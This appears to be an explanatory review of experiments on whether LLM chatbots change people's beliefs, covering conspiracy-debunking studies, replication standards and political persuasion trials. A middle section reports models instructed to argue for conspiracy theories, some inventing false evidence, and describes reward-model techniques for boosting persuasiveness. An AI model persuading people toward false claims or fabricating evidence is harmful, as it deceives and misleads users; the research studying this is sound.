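# Does AI change what people believe? Which findings have been replicated and which have not

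## What counts as AI changing a belief, and as a replicated finding?

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems covered here are large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether contact with these models changes what people believe. Many report that it does, through persuasive conversation, fluent wording, flattery or slanted suggestions. Other researchers have replicated some of these findings, but many still come from a single team, and studies have found contrary results for a few.

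### Measuring a belief

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a vaccine is safe. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a higher minimum wage. The two often change together, but someone can learn that a tax raises less money than they thought and still support it. Researchers usually measure both by asking people to place themselves on a rating scale.

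Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condense each description into one statement. Participants rated the statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain". They then exchanged messages with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, and rated the statement again. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their conspiracy theory than among people who discussed something else.

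There are several ways to express that result, and they are easy to confuse. On a 0–100 scale, a fall of 16.8 points is also a fall of 16.8 percentage points, or 16.8% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 7, one point is a sixth of the range, or 16.7 percentage points. A percentage change compares the fall with where people started. Belief dropped by 21.43% in the group that discussed its theory, which is about 17 points for someone who began at 80 and less than 11 for someone who began at 50. In the news site The Decoder's article on the study, *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds*, a fall of about 20% appears as "about 20 percentage points".

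The third unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average. Dividing the difference between two groups by the SD gives an effect size, often written *d*, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Costello and colleagues report *d* = 1.15, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. Their difference was 16.8 points, which implies an SD of about 14.6 points. But the SD depends on who is in the sample, so if participants have similar scores, the same difference in points gives a larger *d*.

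The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between studies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory and belief rose by 13.6 points, less than the 16.8-point change in the earlier study. But the effect looks larger than the earlier study's in the other two units, with a 25% change and an effect size of 1.19 (in *g*, which is similar to *d*).

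The 16.8 figure is from the original publication. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, but the headline reduction is still about 20%.

### What an experiment adds

Showing that AI changed people's minds takes a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Comparing people's answers before and after is not enough, because answers drift anyway. In the conspiracy study, belief fell by 1.04% even among people who had heard no argument against their theory. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of participants to the persuasive conversation and 40% to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in stubbornness and politics as well as age, so a later difference between them is evidence that the treatment had an effect.

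The control group talked to the same chatbot about an unrelated topic. This placebo chat holds constant the time spent and the novelty of talking to a machine. It does less to control for demand effects, which are shifts in people's answers caused by their guesses about what the researchers want. Someone who has just read three rounds of argument against a theory can guess that the researchers want them to doubt it.

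Two random groups will differ a little by luck, so researchers calculate a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. A significant effect can still be tiny. A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For the 16.8-point effect, the interval was 13.8 to 19.7.

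The 0.05 threshold works only if researchers test what they set out to test. A team that tries ten unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. Preregistration guards against this because researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see any outcomes, and readers can then compare the plan with the paper.

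Preregistration does not catch mistakes in handling data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams rechecked 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final datasets, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. These checks reuse the original data, whereas replication tests whether the effect appears again in new data.

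### Three claims that people run together

Costello and colleagues instructed their model to "very effectively persuade" users out of their conspiracy theories, so their experiment is evidence that AI can change beliefs when told to. The experiment in which a model argued for conspiracies is also evidence of this, but there the model increased belief in them.

A different claim is that AI changes beliefs as a side effect of doing something else, without anyone asking it to persuade. A writing assistant might nudge an author towards one side of an issue, or a chatbot might agree with a mistaken user because people like agreement. Testing this claim requires an experiment in which the model does an ordinary task and researchers measure people's beliefs afterwards.

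The claim that AI is now changing beliefs at scale needs evidence from outside the laboratory about how many people have the relevant conversations, how often, and what they would have believed otherwise. In the first conspiracy experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Multiplying such a figure by the number of people who use chatbots would not give a reliable estimate, because the participants had agreed to discuss their theory with a chatbot instructed to refute it. Most believers may never start that conversation, and those who do can end it. Weak laboratory results do not refute the claim either, because an effect too small for an experiment of a thousand people to detect could matter in a population of millions.

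### Why a first result may not hold up

Chance is the simplest reason. Where a treatment does nothing, about one test in twenty will still cross the 0.05 threshold.

Small samples can also make a real effect look larger than it is. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot truly lowers a belief by 5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and a study puts 50 people in each group. The observed difference must then reach about 8 points to be significant, which will happen roughly one time in four. Every study that finds a significant effect in the expected direction will therefore overstate it by more than half. A replication with 500 people per group would nearly always detect the effect and would put it near 5 points, so the effect would seem to have shrunk even though it was real and had not changed.

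Selective reporting makes this worse, because studies that miss the threshold tend to stay unpublished. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected every outcome they could find in 200 papers, and 89.6% of the 3,066 results were significant. That share would probably be lower if researchers reported failures as readily as successes.

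An effect can also be weaker in one population than in another. When Costello and colleagues ran a supplementary study with respondents from Lucid, a supplier whose participants are relatively inattentive, the reduction was 11 points. Sometimes a result depends on a condition nobody has thought of. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) recount how Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs showed that nerves signal by releasing a chemical, but Loewi and others then failed to repeat it. The original experiment had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond far less.

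### The record in psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) is the best-known test of how often such failures occur. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible and samples large enough to detect the original effects. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, roughly halved, from 0.403 to 0.197.

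The replication teams judged 39% of the effects to have replicated, and 68% were statistically significant when the original and new data were pooled, assuming no bias in the original results. The 36% is not the share of findings that were true. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the experience of the original or replication team did.

The most recent large project is SCORE, which had funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In the replication part, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. The original results replicated for 49.3% of the papers, and for 49.0% of those in psychology. The median correlation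 fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples do not explain these results, since the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which of thirteen measures of success was used.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study plus one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. A successful replication also doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right, because, as Tyner and colleagues point out, both studies can share the same flaw. If a demand effect produced the first result, a faithful replication will produce it again.

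Both projects retested studies published before ChatGPT existed, so neither measured how often research on AI and belief fails to replicate. Their findings still make it reasonable to expect that a replication of a new positive result in this field will show a smaller effect, and may show none.

### When an exact repeat is impossible

Psychologists commonly distinguish two kinds of replication. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by another method. According to *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology*, a conceptual replication can provide evidence that an explanation does not depend on one methodology. A direct replication of the conspiracy study would rerun the conversations with new people, while a conceptual one might give people an AI-written article to read.

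Nosek and Errington think the distinction between direct and conceptual replication does more harm than good. They count a study as a replication only if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, so that a failure would lower confidence in it. Many "conceptual replications" do not meet this definition. If the AI-written article changed nobody's mind, defenders of the original finding could say that conversation is what matters and keep believing the finding. The study would then have tested how far the finding generalises rather than replicated it. This objection seems right, so a successful conceptual replication should count for less when a failure would not have lowered confidence in the claim.

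Findings about AI are also hard to replicate because companies change and withdraw the models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo, about two years after the conspiracy study appeared. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later study of 955 people that used a similar procedure with the newer GPT-4o and two rounds of conversation. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study were no longer available about three months after the first measurements.

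A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In September 2025, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how four language models chose between startup founders, and returned to them a year later. By then, two had been retired and one was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. Researchers can largely avoid it by using open-weight models, whose files they can download, store and run unchanged.

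Researchers can no longer easily check a claim about GPT-4 Turbo in particular, but they can still test a claim about conversation with capable chatbots in general by using a newer model. Finding the effect again with a new model supports the general claim better than an exact repeat would, because the effect is then less likely to be a quirk of one system. Failing to find it is harder to interpret, since the original result may have been a fluke or the new model may argue differently.

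### Five labels for a finding

Findings about AI and belief fall into five groups, according to how far researchers have tested them.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Independently replicated | A team that shares no authors with the first finds the effect again, in new participants |
| Repeated by connected teams | The original authors or their regular collaborators find it again |
| Single study | One paper reports it, and a search turns up no replication |
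| Contested | Some adequate studies support it and others contradict it |
| Tested and not found | A study large enough to detect an effect that matters looks for it without success |

A change of model does not rule out any of the labels, provided that the claim concerns chatbots in general.

Evidence supports distinguishing independent teams from connected ones. *Replications in Psychology Research*, a survey of 100 leading journals, found that replications succeeded significantly less often when the two papers had no authors in common. Connected teams may know the method better, or they may share blind spots and a stake in the result. Their repeats still have value. In a computer simulation in *Replication, a Hallmark of Good Science* (Grant, Snook and Button, 2025), later replication was most likely to succeed when the original author had already repeated the finding once. In the conspiracy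 research, for example, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, three of whom wrote the 2024 paper, so any support it gives the earlier finding comes from a connected team.

Several experiments in one paper still count as a single study. The label "single study" is provisional, because searches miss some replications. The research network FORRT runs a public database, *Has this study been replicated?*, which pairs more than 4,700 findings with attempts to repeat them. FORRT warns users that the database's coverage is incomplete.

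A null result counts only if the study was large enough to be likely to detect a real effect. The imaginary study with 50 people per group would miss a true 5-point effect about three times in four, so a null result from it would not make a finding contested or show that there is no effect.

Each claim gets its own label, because one paper may make several. For example, Costello and colleagues reported both that belief fell after the conversation and that it was still lower two months later. They tested the immediate fall in several samples but followed participants for two months in only one of the two main experiments, so the claim that the effect lasts needs a separate label.

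## Can a conversation with a chatbot lower or raise belief in a false claim?

The best evidence comes from the 2024 conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues and from later experiments that reuse its procedure. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because the rebuttals were generic. Two people may believe that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen for different reasons, and a standard fact sheet may address neither person's reasons. A language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

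### The original experiments

Before the conversation, each participant wrote down the evidence or experiences that had convinced them of their conspiracy theory. In the treatment group, these reasons became the opening message of the chat, so the model's first reply addressed them. The model also received the person's rating of the theory and an instruction to argue in simple language. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers dropped anyone who had described something other than a conspiracy theory or who rated their theory below 50.

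In the first experiment, 72.2% of the 1,055 Americans who completed the opening questions held a qualifying belief. In a second experiment, with 2,286 people and slightly different questions, the treatment and control groups differed by 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 14.7, *d* = 0.79), compared with 16.8 in the first.

The conversations also reduced belief in theories that were politically charged at the time, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 points for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, belief fell by only 5.8 points. The interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the conversations may have very little effect on the most committed believers.

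### The correction

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions will change.

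The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September support the main result. After the new screening, 748 people remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The 16.8-point and 12.3-point estimates both predate the correction. Costello and colleagues did the reanalysis themselves, but they have released the data and code, so others can check it. New experiments are still better evidence because they don't depend on the flawed dataset.

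### Repeats with other models and other theories

Members of the original team ran most of the repeat studies. Esther Boissin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested whether it matters that people know they are talking to a machine. Their paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes a preregistered experiment with GPT-4o in which some participants named a conspiracy theory and others named another kind of poorly supported belief. PsyPost reported that the conversations reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI.

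Costello and colleagues, another connected team, tested conspiracy theories so new that little evidence against them existed. They recruited Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Half of the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

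Compared with the debate about pets, the persuasive conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations in each. That is about half the effect in the original study. The researchers preregistered the main analyses for the Kirk experiment but not for the Trump one. The effect may have been smaller because the model had less information to use. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had explained so little.

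In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories in circulation, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,224 participants. Three of the six authors had also written the 2024 study.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is the closest repeat of the original comparison, and is by the same three authors. It used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, with 903 people. Average belief fell by 14.6 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. The adjusted difference was 13.1 points (*d* = 0.88), which lies between the results of the two 2024 experiments, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell less among people who considered their theory very important (9.8 points) than among others (14.7 points),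 though a gap of that size could be chance.

Evidence from outside this group is limited. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Nyhan did not co-write the 2024 study, but his remark included no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't judge the experiments from it.

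In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Younger people, those who already knew ChatGPT and those who accepted the scientific consensus were more likely to find its answers credible. These are associations between people's characteristics and their ratings, so they do not show whether using ChatGPT changed anyone's belief.

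### Does the evidence do the work?

Several features of the original conversation could have lowered participants' belief ratings. The model politely presented counterevidence, and participants may have thought of it as a neutral authority. The measurement could also have contributed, because the statement participants rated often included their own reasons for believing the theory. Someone who conceded that those reasons were wrong might have given a lower rating while still believing the theory.

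In the other experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They gave 1,290 people different versions of the procedure with GPT-4, each with one feature changed.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
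| Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement omits the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving evidence | 10.3 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning had a clearly different effect from the standard conversation. Its messages still called people's theories false and were meant to persuade them, but used more stories and metaphors and focused more on the harm that conspiracy beliefs cause. Belief fell by about a third as much as in the standard conversation. Part of that fall may be ordinary drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about something else.

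The other versions support a weaker conclusion than the table suggests, because each had between 127 and 164 participants. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the change removed more than half of the effect. When participants knew the AI's aim, the results are compatible with a reduction in belief anywhere from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger than in the standard version. The AI can have a large effect without seeming neutral or friendly, but seeming either could still increase the effect.

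Trust in the source probably increases the effect. Costello and colleagues pooled data from 2,594 people in three experiments and found that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below the average, still changed their belief by 10.7 points. Boissin's experiment also suggests that the effect does not require trust in AI, since the conversations worked when people thought a human expert was writing.

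Rapport seems to matter less. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, belief fell by 11.8 points among participants who received a single message answering their reasons, with no chance to reply. After adjustment, the message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so exchanging messages may add about a fifth of the effect or nothing.

That result seems to conflict with the experiments on Trump and Kirk, in which the conversation beat the list of facts, also a single message, by about 6 points. The most likely explanation is that everyone got the same list, whereas the message in *Just the Facts* addressed what each person had written. Neither study compared a tailored message with an untailored one, so this is an inference.

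The Trump experiment also suggests that facts may not account for the whole effect. Few facts were available, so the model relied less on evidence and argument than it had for well-known theories. It put more emphasis on what nobody yet knew and on the need for credible sources, and belief still fell. The version without facts in *Just the Facts* had excluded reasoning as well as evidence. The two findings are consistent if what lowers belief is a relevant argument, which can include pointing out that nothing supports a theory.

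Demand effects, in which participants change their answers to please the researchers, are harder to rule out. If they caused the drop in belief, announcing the AI's aim should have lowered ratings further, and it did not. But participants may have guessed the aim anyway, in which case the announcement gave them no new information. The version without facts is a better test because its aim was just as obvious. Belief fell by only 3.8 points in that version, so a wish to please can explain at most about a third of the standard effect, unless people feel more obliged to give in to a good argument than to a poor one.

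### How long the reduction lasts

In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues recontacted participants after 10 days and again after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, belief in the chosen theory changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points in either direction. The 14% who did not return may have been the ones whose belief had recovered, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that all of them had returned fully to their original belief. The difference between the groups was still 12.7 points.

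This persistence is also evidence against demand effects, because a rating given to please a researcher would probably not last two months. During that time, participants could return to the friends and websites that had supported their theory. It is unknown whether the change lasts a year.

Costello and colleagues also followed up with participants in the study of unfolding theories, but asked them about new events, to see whether the earlier conversation had made them more sceptical in general. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged a man with a second. Among people who had debated the first attempt with the model, the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second attempt were about half those in the comparison groups.

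The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, but its results were less encouraging. It asked about an attack on a Michigan church that took place two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. People who had talked with the model scored 0.5 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the attack, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. They also scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories. That difference was barely significant, and it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. The evidence that a single conversation makes people more sceptical of the next theory is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

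### When the model argues for the conspiracy

If relevant arguments change minds, a model should also be able to raise belief in a false claim by arguing for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, is the July 2026 version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a theory they felt uncertain about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false.

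The 13.6-point rise in belief came from the first experiment, for which the researchers had removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points from a starting average of 55. The two changes are too close to tell which was larger. But belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The second experiment used the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to the public. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

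These experiments had no control group that talked about something unrelated. The gap of about 25 points between the two directions is still reliable, because participants were assigned at random. Working out how much of the gap was a rise and how much was a fall requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. That is reasonable, since belief moved little in the control groups of related studies. The participants were undecided at the start, so the results do not show that a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory to believe it.

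After hearing an AI argue for a conspiracy, participants learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below. But the correction came immediately, and people who have just learned that they were deceived have an unusually clear idea of what answer the researchers expect. Because the researchers corrected everyone, they also could not measure how long the false belief would have lasted without correction.

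A third experiment also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the conspiracy theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The rise was smaller partly because in 14.8% of the conversations the model did not make the case for the conspiracy, and often ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. The model was also less persuasive when it did make the case, raising belief only 64% as much as the ordinary model had.

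The instruction did not remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive facts or leaving out the context that would explain them. Even without the instruction, most of what the models told people in favour of conspiracies was accurate. Participants respond to what looks like evidence and have little chance to check it during a conversation, so the finding that evidence drives these effects does not guarantee that they favour the truth.

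How readily a model will promote a conspiracy theory also depends on its developer. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four of the most advanced models at the time, all explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, by 20.9 with Grok 4 and by 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, because that model argued against the conspiracy in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it. In those conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude and more than 80% for the other two.

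The same participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the model argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for the theory, and neither rise was statistically significant. People who had become more convinced of a theory were apparently still reluctant to endorse it in public. Costello and colleagues take this gap between belief and willingness to post as further evidence against demand effects, since participants could guess the researchers' aim equally well on both questions.

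### A label for each claim

Connected teams have repeated the finding that belief falls immediately after the conversation. Experiments have found this with several models and several kinds of theory, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on every experiment described here that has published results. If Nyhan published his experiments with their numbers, the finding would count as independently replicated.

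The claim that the reduction lasts for two months rests on a single study.

The evidence that a chatbot can raise belief in a false claim also comes from a single study, although it included four experiments and five models. An immediate correction undoes the rise in belief, and an instruction to be accurate weakens it. These two findings make the effect less alarming, but each also comes from a single study.

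## How far do chatbots move political attitudes?

Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory, but political disputes also depend on values and party loyalty. Two large studies published in December 2025 found that chatbots can still change political attitudes, although theories of politically motivated reasoning predict that people will resist facts that favour the other side. The research teams were connected, as David Rand and Hause Lin worked on both studies.

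### Three experiments in Britain

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Its three experiments drew 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

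On average, the conversation moved attitudes 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after the first experiment, but the reduction in belief in the 2024 conspiracy study showed no sign of fading after two months. The British participants were paid survey-takers rather than a representative sample, but weighting them to match the population by age, sex and education gave nearly the same results.

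Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations barely helped. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model predicts how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies will be, and the system sends the one rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models, from a baseline of 7.3, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models.

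Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way. The small model can run on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so this system still depended on a large commercial model.

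Companies' own post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than personalization does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. Preferences moved about 3 points toward the candidate it argued for, and about 34% of that shift remained after 41 days.

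The effects were two to three times as large before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland as in the US experiment. Among people who had intended to vote for the other candidate, stated vote choice changed by roughly 10 percentage points in both, compared with about 2 points in the US. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that new facts made little difference. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, and the three electorates differ in many other ways. In a smaller US experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, support shifted by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup.

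In the peer reviews that *Nature* published for the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee argued that people who join survey panels and agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to persuasion. In their published reply, Lin and colleagues accepted this and added that campaigns would find it hard to get their opponents' supporters to start such a conversation.

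Referees also asked whether a shift of 2 or 3 points matters in practice, since a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. The researchers cited in reply the changes in stated vote choice and the new experiments in Canada and Poland, which they had added during the review. They had no data on actual votes because they told participants about the study's purpose before election day to avoid influencing the result.

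The longest dispute was about statistics. The supplementary material contained more than 40 outcome models, and a referee wanted a correction for the number of tests. Lin and colleagues replied that they had preregistered their main outcomes and that the Canadian and Polish results confirmed the American ones. The referee answered that some secondary findings would not survive a correction, but was satisfied after a further revision. Lin and colleagues' reply is convincing for the main effect but less so for finer comparisons, such as differences between policy topics.

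### Tests by other teams

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 101-point scale, for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points and for a set of four other policies by 3.2 points. Messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, so the effect did not depend on trust in AI.

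*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested conversations with seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition or against a $15 minimum wage. The share of people who took the model's side was 20.3 percentage points higher on tuition and 13.6 points higher on the minimum wage than in a control group, most of whom watched an unrelated video. Campaign advertisements had smaller effects. In the second experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view, and the average effect ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

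These figures are in different units from the British ones, so the larger numbers don't necessarily mean larger changes in attitude. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who expressed any support for a position. Someone who moves one step on a five-point scale, from neutral to mild agreement, counts fully towards that share, even though their attitude has changed only a little.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used GPT-4o to move people towards moderate views. The first experiment had 811 participants, all Americans with a view on US support for Ukraine. The treatment group talked to a model that argued for keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. By Walter's measure, polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the control group. The control group also talked to a chatbot, but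 one instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinions. If it succeeded, part of the 20-point difference came from the control group becoming more polarised.

Walter's follow-up is more valuable. About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey with a different design and a different researcher's name, so that it would seem unrelated. The effect was still statistically significant. Demand effects are unlikely to explain this, since people who do not know they are in a follow-up have no reason to please the original researcher.

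The second experiment, with 838 people, was about immigration. Conversations with an AI, conversations with a paid human persuader and a static text each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them. This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. The remaining participants were likely to drift somewhat towards the middle even without persuasion, so the 10-point figure is probably too high.

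Independent teams have replicated the basic finding that a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade changes political attitudes straight away. Chen and colleagues and Walter, who worked on neither of the two large studies, found the effect on different issues. However, Hackenburg, Chen and Walter all recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, so any peculiarity of its users could affect all three sets of results.

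The finding that part of the effect lasts about a month has also been independently replicated, though only Walter's experiment on Ukraine comes from outside the connected teams. The estimate that about a third to two fifths of the effect remains comes only from Hackenburg's and Lin's studies.

### Does information explain the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.3 points, and an instruction to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the most of the eight. Two techniques that political scientists had developed for human persuaders did worse than the basic instruction. One was to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other was to draw out the listener's views before arguing.

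The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Conversations were more persuasive under instructions that produced more claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The instructions also changed other features of the conversations, so the correlation cannot show that the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

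In experiments in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts and evidence, and those models were significantly less persuasive. A referee pointed out that the instruction also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The models may therefore have been less persuasive because they were barred from reasoning rather than because they lacked facts. The version without facts in *Just the Facts* has the same problem.

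The main contrary evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who reused Hackenburg's information instruction word for word. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people taking the model's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
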